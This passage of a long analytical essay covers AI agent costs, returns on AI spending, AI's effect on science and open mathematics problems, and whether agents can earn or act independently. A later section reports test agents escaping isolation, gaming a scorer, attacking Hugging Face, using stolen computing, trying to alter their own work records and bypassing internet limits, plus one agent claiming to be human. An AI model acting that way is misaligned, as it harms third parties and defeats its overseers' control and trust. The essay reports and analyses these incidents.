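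Ord read the costs off a METR chart, on which human software engineers cost $120 an hour. Agents were much cheaper on tasks well within their abilities. Grok 4, from xAI, cost as little as 40 cents an hour, and OpenAI's o3 cost $40. But costs rose steeply as tasks approached the limit of each model's abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour at its time horizon of an hour and a half.

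At that rate, one attempt by o3 costs $525. It succeeds half the time, so each success costs about $1,050 on average, not counting the cost of checking which attempts failed. A person would do the job for $180.

These models are now old, and Ord listed several weaknesses in his analysis. It covered few models, and the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates that could have been several times too high. Even if they were four times too high, o3 would still have cost more than the engineer.

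The steep rise may be partly due to agents rereading their own work. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that most of the cost of coding agents comes from input, because an agent collects information as it works and repeatedly feeds it back into the model. The amount of text also varies so widely between tasks and between runs that the bill is hard to predict.

An agent that adds 1,000 tokens at each step and rereads everything so far will read 55,000 tokens in 10 steps and about 5 million in 100, which is about 92 times as much. Developers charge less for text the model has recently processed, but agents still cost far more than chatbots.

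Prices for a given level of ability have been falling quickly. If they keep halving every four months, as in Eth and Davidson's evidence, work that cost $350 an hour would cost about $44 an hour after a year and less than $6 after two. So any particular task can keep getting cheaper for agents to do, even while the hardest tasks they can do remain expensive. Ord expects practical use of agents to fall further and further behind METR's trend, but if prices keep dropping this fast, the delay might be only a year or so.

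Estimates of price trends differ partly because they measure different things. A buyer who only needs a certain benchmark score can switch to the cheapest new model that reaches it and may save a great deal, while one who always uses the best model may pay more each year. The price per task can also rise while the price per token falls. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses four times as many tokens, each task costs twice as much.

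*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tracks both kinds of price using 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models, from February 2024 to August 2026. It calculates price per task by multiplying each model's price per token by the number of tokens the model writes on a fixed set of tests. This method accounts for models' answers getting longer but misses most of the rereading that drives up the cost of agents. About two thirds of the prices per task rely on token counts from a later date, and list prices leave out the discounts that large customers negotiate.

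Computing bills vary widely between companies. They were a minor expense at the software company that He and colleagues studied. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents costs, at list prices, twice what a person paid $150 an hour earns in eight hours, so a fall in the price of computing would matter much more there.

### Whether customers get their money's worth

Most firms don't yet report a return from AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three.

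Anthropic's existing customers are nonetheless spending about nine times as much as they did a year ago. More than 11,900 customers paid it at least $100,000 over 12 months, and around 250 paid at least $10 million. The survey and the sales figures can both be right if a minority of firms use AI heavily while most have barely started. The survey also covers the previous three years, and agents were of little use for most of that time.

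Rising sales are better evidence than an executive's forecast, because customers are spending money. But firms can also spend because they expect a benefit they haven't yet seen. A company that tells its engineers to use more AI will see its bill rise within weeks, but may not know for years whether its software is better. Demirer and colleagues found a gap between code written and software released, which suggests that some customers will be disappointed when they check their results.

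Anthropic also depends heavily on a few customers. Five of them provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are shareholders as well as customers, so some of Anthropic's sales may not be independent evidence of demand.

AI could be a poor investment even if it is well worth using, because satisfied customers may not pay enough. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which people said how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots. The answers implied that chatbots were worth substantially more to their users than AI companies earned from them. Competition tends to leave that extra value with customers. Price cuts on new models and negotiated discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and cheaper open models could force it to cut prices again.

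### What a funding cut would stop

If investors lost confidence, AI wouldn't stop improving straight away. Developers would still have their chips, trained models and nearly finished data centres. Epoch AI suggested in 2025 that developers could keep enlarging their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two, even if their total computing power grew more slowly, by diverting computing power from other uses.

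Anthropic could keep operating for some time. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the November share sales raised about $107 billion more, before deducting fees and any proceeds that went to existing shareholders. The total is more than three times the $70 billion of commitments due within a year. To cover the remaining $825 billion, Anthropic would need much higher revenue, new investors or a renegotiation with its suppliers. Several of those suppliers own part of the company and would lose money if it collapsed.

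Other companies would have less time. Based on its 2025 figures, OpenAI would have had to cut its costs by about 60% to match its revenue. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which supply computing to Microsoft, may be even more exposed. Their share prices swung for weeks in autumn 2026 as interest rates rose and investors worried that lenders might withdraw.

The projects that take longest to pay off, such as new chip factories and the data centres planned for the end of the decade, would be most at risk. Research would also slow, unless AI had already become good enough at it to speed up progress without more chips. Companies that already profit from agents would have no reason to stop using them, and might pay less for computing if other buyers dropped out.

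Cheap computing after an AI crash wouldn't last as long as the cheap bandwidth that followed the telecoms crash of 2001, when bankrupt companies left behind optical fibre that was usable for decades. About 75% of Microsoft's capital spending in the third quarter went on short-lived assets such as processors, up from 50% a year earlier. If nobody paid to replace them, there would eventually be less computing even for the models people already use.

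## Which problems AI has been put to work on

If profit determines how developers use their computing power, AI should mostly work on problems that pay, and much of it does. For example, developers build training environments mainly for jobs with many customers. But in October 2026 OpenAI also published AI-written work on hundreds of open problems in mathematics, few of which anyone could expect to profit from solving.

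Either people put AI to work on some problems for reasons other than profit, or some problems have become so cheap to attempt that a small reward is enough. Both explanations seem to fit mathematics. Many other fields have slow, expensive steps that AI hasn't made cheaper.

### How a slow step holds back a field

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks, such as designing an experiment, running it and analysing the results. In his model, the effect of AI on a field depends on the share of tasks it can do, how good it is at them, and how badly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. A number called θ measures this last effect. Jones cites a study of hundreds of fields that put θ at about −1 for the median field, though it did so by comparing people with each other, not with machines. At that value, progress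 per dollar is proportional to

1 / [γ√(μ/M) + (1 − γ)√(w/H)]²

Here γ is the share of tasks that machines do. A unit of work costs μ/M from a machine (the machine's price divided by its productivity) and w/H from a person.

Suppose a unit of work costs $100 from a person and $1 from AI. If people do everything, the expression in square brackets is 10. If AI takes over 30% of the tasks in drug research and people still do the other 70%, mostly running trials, the expression falls to 7.3 and progress per dollar rises about 1.9-fold. If AI takes over 95% of the tasks in mathematics, the expression falls to 1.45 and progress per dollar rises about 48-fold. Even if AI were free, progress per dollar would only roughly double in drug research, compared with a 400-fold rise in mathematics.

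These gains are larger than Amdahl's law would give, because the model assumes a funder can spend the money saved on the remaining tasks. This assumption overstates the gains for drug research, since a company can pay for more trials but can't get five years of results in one year.

Jones calculates that the limit on how much AI can speed up progress depends heavily on the share of research tasks it takes over. If AI took over a quarter of what human researchers now do, progress could rise at most fourfold, even if research machines became infinitely productive. If it took over 90%, the limit would be 225-fold. He points out that a computer can do a calculation in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced by nearly as much.

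Funders also care how much the progress is worth. Suppose a dollar of drug research used to return $3 of value and a dollar of mathematics 10 cents. With the gains above, they would return about $5.60 and $4.80. A funder who would never have paid for mathematics might now do so, even though theorems are no more valuable than before. Incentives can therefore direct AI towards a field because its results are valuable or because they are cheap to produce.

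### Scientists use AI where they have data

To apply the model to a real field, researchers would have to list the field's tasks and test AI on each. Jones's example is PaperBench, a test that breaks the work of replicating 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks. The best AI system in 2025 could do 21% of that work. A similar list for drug research would have to include laboratory and hospital work, on which AI is much harder to test. The other tests Jones mentions cover mathematics and software engineering, which AI developers also know well.

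*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) is the largest study of how scientists use AI. Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to recognise AI use from titles and abstracts, then ran it on 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It identified about 311,000 that used AI.

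A second model placed each paper in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together, so that Hao and colleagues could measure how widely a batch of papers was spread. Batches of AI papers were 4.63% less spread out than batches of other papers, and the gap appeared in more than 70% of over 200 sub-fields. Papers that cited the same AI work also cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI work. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that scientists were crowding around popular results instead of building a new field together.

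Hao and colleagues found that scientists used AI most in topics with plenty of data, where it is easiest to apply. AI use had almost no relationship with funding priority, which suggests that funders' priorities did not determine where scientists used it.

Scientists also had personal reasons to use AI. Those who did published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years earlier. Some of that gap presumably exists because ambitious scientists adopt new tools sooner, though the differences in papers and citations remained among scientists with similar early careers. A young biologist who wants to lead a laboratory has good reason to choose a topic with a large dataset, even if society needs research on another topic more.

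The evidence that AI narrows science as a whole is weaker. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and they could cover less ground than other papers without reducing what the rest of science covers. Scientists who used AI on a popular topic might have studied that topic anyway. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of their data also predates today's language models, which can work with old papers and field notes that earlier methods couldn't use.

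### When AI makes neglected subjects cheaper

Jones cites Gans for the more hopeful view that AI can improve exploratory search in uncertain areas. If so, AI could widen research instead of narrowing it. The best test so far is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape. Scientists used to need months or years of laboratory work to determine one shape. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* describes how, in July 2021, they gained free access to hundreds of thousands of predictions almost overnight.

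Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no known structure before the release rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, also use the release as evidence that AI can redirect scientists' attention.

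This seems to contradict Hao and colleagues, but the same explanation could account for both results. Most AI methods are easiest to use on subjects that people have already studied heavily. AlphaFold2 removed much of the work needed to start studying an obscure protein, so more scientists began studying them.

Hill and Stein found no evidence so far of an increase in early-stage drug development aimed at the newly mapped proteins, though one may come later. A company needs to know more than a protein's shape to develop a drug, and it still has to pay for trials and find enough patients to buy the drug.

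The same costs limit what AI can do for diseases with small markets. Suppose a company expects a drug for a rare disease to earn $250 million. If discovering the drug would cost $100 million and testing it $200 million, the company wouldn't start. If AI cut the cost of discovery to $10 million, the total would fall to $210 million and the company would go ahead. But if the drug would earn only $150 million, the company would lose money even if discovery were free. AI that speeds up only discovery would therefore help most with diseases whose markets were already almost large enough. Market size would still influence which drugs companies develop, as it did in the earlier studies.

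### Old problems in mathematics

Pure mathematics needs no patients or laboratories, and a proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof's logic. Jones expects very capable AI to bring enormous gains in fields like this. Profit also explains little about what mathematicians choose to study.

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists 1,217 of them. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that the model had only found published solutions he didn't know about.

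AI soon began to actually solve some of the problems. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Cunningham and Shetty quote, counted "fifty-odd" solved with its help by spring 2026, with about 600 to go. He said AI had been very good at exploring a long tail of problems and solving the easiest. He compared the tools to machines that can jump two metres, which reach the tops of the lowest walls but are bad at making partial progress up a higher one. When better models arrive, people try them on the remaining problems and solve a few more.

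Bloom thinks many of AI's early successes were modest. In Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), *FrontierMath Erdős*, he writes that many of the problems were obscure and that mathematicians had forgotten them until his website made them popular. Their solutions often needed only simple changes to well-known techniques, but experts presumably thought their time was better spent on other work. The website made the problems easy to find, and AI reduced the effort needed to attempt them.

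Ease of checking also influenced which problems AI worked on. One team ran an agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that people had translated into Lean for a public library, and the agent resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the team attempted whatever had already been translated, regardless of its mathematical interest. Two earlier tests of AI on open problems included only problems whose answers a computer could check directly, such as finding a particular graph. Most open problems require a general proof instead.

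### What $300 buys

Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose the unsolved Erdős problems he considered most interesting and difficult. He chose 68 that were open in August 2026, each important enough that a solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. To solve a problem, a model had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

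At $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate, each solution costs about $10,000. That would pay a mathematician earning $150 an hour for less than two weeks' work, and people had studied some of these problems for decades.

One of Astra's later solutions settled a question that Erdős posed in 1931, when he was 18, and called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection adds up to a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős asked how small the largest number in such a set could be, and suspected that in a set of n numbers it was always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fixed fraction, there is a set whose largest number is smaller than that fraction of 2ⁿ.

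Extra attempts with larger budgets produced that solution, bringing Astra's total to five solved problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at more than $220,000, or over $44,000 per solved problem. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. Most of the money went on failures, including 172 completed attempts at 56 problems that Astra never solved. A funder can't know in advance which attempts will succeed, so the average cost per solved problem is the better guide to what it costs to solve such problems.

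The requirement to use Lean may make Astra look worse at mathematics than it is, because a model could find a proof and then run out of money while translating it into Lean. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the Lean library lacked a result that the paper could cite.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

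On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published its much larger collection of 722 manuscripts, which cover 372 groups of results. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. The claimed full solutions cover about 6% of the problems the model attempted.

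Each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts used as much, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each problem fully solved, not counting the cost of developing the model. The higher total is about what OpenAI spent in an hour in 2025.

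The claims include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important problem in computer science, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. But only 42% of the main results came with complete Lean proofs. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements in Lean matched the original problems.

Errors appeared almost immediately. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative said OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification.

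Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says OpenAI's outside advisers had confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says they had not endorsed them. The second account seems more likely, since Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

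A Lean proof may not verify the written proof it accompanies. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for how fluids move. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

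On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results but withheld the proof of one. It says the model proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Five physicists are deciding what to do with the 1,147-page proof and want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it.

The collection has nonetheless changed what AI appears able to do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's October release. All 68 had been open two months earlier.

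### What a company gets from a theorem

OpenAI had practical reasons to pay for this work. It says it expanded its mathematical evaluations because its models had reached the top of the existing tests, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. An unsolved problem is a useful test because the model can't have memorised the answer. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University says many companies expect general intelligence to come from combining machine learning with mathematical precision. A company may therefore value the methods it develops more than the theorems.

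Prestige probably matters too. The premature announcement in 2025 suggests that OpenAI's staff were eager to claim a breakthrough. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem alleged that OpenAI spent about $15 million on computing for its solution, and that the company denied their accusations. The problem carries a $1 million prize, so if the figure is roughly right, the prize can't have been the reason OpenAI worked on it.

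Mathematics therefore shows that AI will work on problems with no obvious market, but it doesn't show that AI is free of human incentives. OpenAI chose to run the evaluation and paid for the computing. The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the prompt instructed the model to solve each problem even if it was open. Epoch AI paid for its attempts because it wanted to measure AI, and it would have learned something even if every attempt had failed.

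It is still unclear how much human help the work needed. OpenAI told reporters that a single agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, thinks people should treat this claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. If staff spent weeks guiding the model, the computing bill would understate the cost of the work.

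Prestige also has a limit as a source of funding, because the thousandth AI solution to an obscure problem won't make headlines the way the first solution to a famous one does. Once models can solve such problems routinely, the problems will also stop being useful as tests. After that, work on the remaining obscure problems will depend on people who want the answers, or on AI becoming cheap enough for hobbyists to pay for it.

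### The problems that falling costs leave behind

Falling costs will help most with clearly stated problems whose answers are easy to check. Suppose a few specialists would together pay $2,000 for a proof of an obscure conjecture, and each $100 attempt by AI has a one-in-five chance of finding one. Finding a proof then costs $500 in computing on average. If the proof is written in Lean, a mathematician might need an hour, at $150, to confirm that it proves the right statement. The total is $650, so the attempt is worthwhile. If the proofs are written in ordinary language, she may have to spend ten hours on each of five attempts to find the right one. The checking alone would cost $7,500, which is more than the specialists would pay.

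Similar problems exist outside mathematics, such as bugs in little-used software that already has good tests, or questions scientists could answer with data they have already collected. Each may be worth little, but there are very many.

AI will be harder to apply to problems without data. Hao and colleagues worry most about questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for which there is often little evidence to collect. They think AI will have to help scientists make new observations and run new experiments, as well as analyse existing data.

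Many other problems have not yet been formulated. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their test measures whether AI can solve a question, not whether it can find one. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says it is often much harder to discover the statement of a crucial intermediate result than to prove it. OpenAI could give its model 4,000 problems because mathematicians had already formulated them.

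Rapid progress on cheap problems could eventually draw money towards expensive ones. Jones argues that growth across the whole economy depends more on the fields that advance slowly than on those that advance quickly. Under the price effect in Acemoglu's theory, speeding up slow steps could then become more profitable. If AI could suggest thousands of promising drugs a year, for instance, companies would have much more reason to invest in automated laboratories and faster trials. They would start with diseases whose patients or insurers could pay, while drugs for the rarest diseases or the poorest patients would still need a government or charity to fund their trials.

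## Whether AI agents can act or earn without a human paying for it

OpenAI chose the mathematics problems its model worked on, but an AI agent with its own money could choose its own problems, without having to interest a company, government or charity in the answers. There is no public evidence that such an agent exists, but some agents have ignored the people paying for them, and others have tried to run businesses.

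Suppose a company runs an agent that uses $1,000 of computing a month. If the agent attacks another firm's computers instead of doing its job, it is disobedient, but the company still pays the bill. If it earns $1,200 a month from customers, it is self-supporting, but the company can still shut it down. It becomes independent only if it also controls the $200 surplus and nobody can take the money back or switch the agent off.

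Even an independent agent would have to please customers to earn the $1,200. It could spend only the $200, a sixth of its revenue, on things no person wanted.

### Agents that ignored their instructions

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, where Wijk and Cotra work, published the investigation in August.

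Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, so they looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents expected the scorer to reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. They broke into a real company to get around that check, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched it on.

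The agents knew the attack was outside their instructions. One agent noted this in its reasoning, then continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others.

OpenAI paid for nearly all of this. But the agents also used computing that another company's customer had rented, without that customer's permission. When an agent steals computing, someone still pays for it, but without having agreed to. The agent could keep running this way without earning anything until the victim noticed.

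The investigation was also expensive. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of AI credits, which OpenAI provided, to study roughly a week of activity. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI also limited the questions they could investigate and could remove confidential information from the report.

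Anthropic had similar trouble. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly. Anthropic blamed "recklessness" in the narrow pursuit of a task.

### Whether the agents had aims of their own

Some of this behavior looks like the pursuit of independent aims. As the instrumental-goals argument predicts, the agents sought access and resources that would help them succeed. In the records Wijk and colleagues studied, at least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own work. But whenever the agents gave a reason for this, the reason was to fool the automatic scorer rather than people.

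In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, Acemoglu (2026) blames the way developers train their models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for scoring well on imperfect measures, such as user approval, completed tasks or test results. A model can often raise its score by cheating or by sounding more confident than it should. He calls this "distorted intelligence".

He also suspects the problem gets worse as developers retrain the same large model for coding, then legal work, then advanced mathematics. Each round may add a skill but unpredictably distort the model's behavior in other areas. He admits the models are too complex for anyone to be sure of this. He would prefer measures that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined work.

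Infobae's *Inteligencia distorsionada* (2026) quotes an earlier version of Acemoglu's argument, from September. He wrote that people have a car with an impressive engine but steering and brakes that don't work, not a supercar with a mind of its own that wants to take over the driving.

Gans replies that these agents are "super AND distorted". In his view, Acemoglu is describing the danger that AI safety researchers have worried about since Bostrom's paperclip example, in which a very capable system pursues a badly specified goal. The July attack supports Gans on this point, because a weaker agent with the same faulty incentives would have failed its task without getting into anyone's computers.

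The philosopher Ken Archer, writing with Nobel Suhendra, offers a third explanation in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026). He argues that the incidents show the limits of AI's general intelligence. When a plan runs into obstacles, a person can step back and ask whether it still makes sense, whereas he thinks a language model can only continue the story it has been given. This fits agents that carried on with impossible tasks. But they recognised that the tasks were impossible and that the attack was out of bounds, so they could at least notice that something was wrong with the plan.

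The explanations matter because they suggest different remedies. Developers have a fair chance of correcting the behavior if a faulty reward caused it, but a system with aims of its own would have a reason to hide them during the correction.

One way to test Acemoglu's account would be to look for the cause in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to find out whether such behavior can be traced to particular training runs, which the August investigation didn't cover. Acemoglu's account would look much stronger if agents stopped breaking into systems once a developer changed the reward, and weaker if they pursued the same unrequested aim in unrelated jobs where nobody was scoring them.

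### Pauses in training

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work after the incidents. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

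OpenAI soon had to stop again after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model didn't reliably keep to its authorised tasks in tests.

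People could still switch the agents off. The attack on Hugging Face died down partly because many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. But being able to stop an agent helps only when somebody knows what it is doing. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI didn't establish until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

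Such delays complicate Gans's preference for correcting harms as they appear. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* explains that his study's case for learning from real use is weaker if people can't reverse the decision to deploy AI.

Withholding a finished model is better evidence of restraint than a two-week pause, because the developer gives up sales. But the developer may also have had a commercial reason to withhold it, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Elsewhere, the pressure to continue was obvious. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run. The heaviest users of coding agents among its researchers more than doubled their use in October, so the September pause either ended quickly or left out most of the models they relied on. Infobae reports that Amodei accepted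 the need for a slower pace but said competition kept Anthropic from slowing down alone.

### Shops run by AI

A disobedient agent with no income can't keep running for long once its owner stops paying for it. In 2025, Anthropic began testing whether an agent could earn money by running a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It ran the test, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in realistic settings. An agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock and set the prices.

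The Decoder reports that Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, such as Dutch specialities, but bad at making a profit. Anthropic says its staff talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At one point, Claudius claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

For the second phase, Anthropic upgraded the model, gave it customer-tracking software and installed machines in New York and London. It also made another agent, Seymour Cash, chief executive. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2026), weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

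This was a real improvement, but the agents had a lot of help. The first shop was in the lunchroom of the AI's developer, and people from Andon Labs handled the stock. A small profit on snacks might not have covered the labour, space and computing at market prices. Customers elsewhere could also be tougher. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a similar vending machine that went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated the agent into giving away everything it had.

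Andon Labs tried a harder version in April 2026, with a shop on an expensive San Francisco street. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, then gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, at least at first.

Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026) describes what Luna did with the money. Luna found contractors to renovate the shop, advertised for staff, interviewed them and hired two people at $22 to $24 an hour. It also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet seat covers for the staff toilet but put them on sale instead. Mistakes in the rota closed the shop for several days.

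After five months, Luna had just over $60,000 left. *KI-Agentin Luna* (etailment, 2026) reports that Luna's revenue was about $20,000 and that Andon Labs had to pay Anthropic about the same amount for AI. One history book cost $48 in the shop and $25 elsewhere. Andon Labs also had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law.

These figures imply that Luna spent about $60,000 from its budget. If that included $37,500 in rent, another $20,000 for AI would have left only $2,500 for five months of wages and stock, so Andon Labs probably paid for the AI separately. The real loss would then be closer to $60,000 than $40,000.

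Cheaper AI alone wouldn't have made the shop profitable, because the rent was almost twice the revenue. A person might have lost money there too, since new shops often do. Andon Labs had no human-run shop for comparison. Luna's founders say they opened the shop to study AI, not to make money.

Andon Labs has since given another agent, Mona, a café to run in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes the first two weeks, too short a period to show whether Mona can cover its costs. A café with an AI manager also attracts curious customers who may not come back.

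Agents do much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs an imaginary vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, some of which try to cheat it, and deal with late deliveries and refund demands. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

Andon Labs charts the models' running costs separately. A model writes 60 to 100 million tokens in a simulated year, which would cost $900 to $1,500 at $15 per million. That is well below Astra's balance, though the text the model rereads would add a lot to the cost. The simulated machine's location costs only $2 a day, compared with about $250 a day for Luna's shop.

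If agents became profitable, the most honest ones might not earn the most. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told reporters that more ruthless models had made more money in tests. An owner who kept whichever agent earned the most could end up selecting for the behavior Acemoglu warns about.

### What a self-supporting agent would have to earn

An agent could support itself by selling programming or research online, where, unlike in a shop, it would pay no rent and need no one to stack shelves. A February 2026 estimate of when this might be possible depends on whether the agent can set up a business, what its work costs, and who checks the results.

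The agent's chance of finishing a long task is

p = 0.5^((t/T)^κ)

Here t is how long the task would take a person, T is the agent's 50% time horizon, and κ describes how the risk of failure changes during the task. Ord had suggested that the risk stays constant, which makes κ equal to 1. An agent that finishes half of its one-hour tasks would then finish a quarter of its two-hour tasks. In a later analysis of METR's data, Gus Hamilton found that κ might be between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. When κ is below 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task.

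The estimate uses 0.7 and assumes that a person would need 160 hours to set up the business, including finding customers and arranging payments, and that time horizons double every seven months.

| Time horizon | Date in the estimate | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | September 2026 | 0.8% | 8% |
| 20 hours | April 2027 | 5% | 41% |
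| 40 hours | November 2027 | 16% | 83% |
| 80 hours | June 2028 | 32% | 98% |
| 160 hours | January 2029 | 50% | 99.9% |

These dates already look too late. The newest models reached a horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks by November 2026, a year ahead of this schedule. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 160 hours by the middle of 2027.

But those tasks come with clear instructions and automatic grading, which a new business doesn't have. OpenAI's figures for real research tasks in October imply a horizon of only about two and a half hours. With κ at 0.7, an agent with that horizon would have about three chances in a million of setting up the business. OpenAI's success rates fall more slowly with task length than that calculation assumes, and a curve fitted to them gives a chance of about 1%. Both estimates are very uncertain because they are extrapolated from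 tasks of a few hours to a month's work.

The last column of the table is also optimistic because it treats the attempts as independent. If an agent fails because it doesn't understand what customers want, it may fail ten times for the same reason. Somebody has to pay for the failed attempts, so the first self-supporting agent would probably start with a human investor or stolen money.

### Whether the work would pay

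Suppose the agent has set up its business and has a horizon of 40 hours. It sells jobs that would take a person 40 hours, for which someone paid $150 an hour would charge $6,000. The estimate assumes that each hour of human work takes the agent 80 steps at 22 cents each, so one attempt costs $704 in computing. Half of its attempts succeed, so each successful job costs $1,408 on average.

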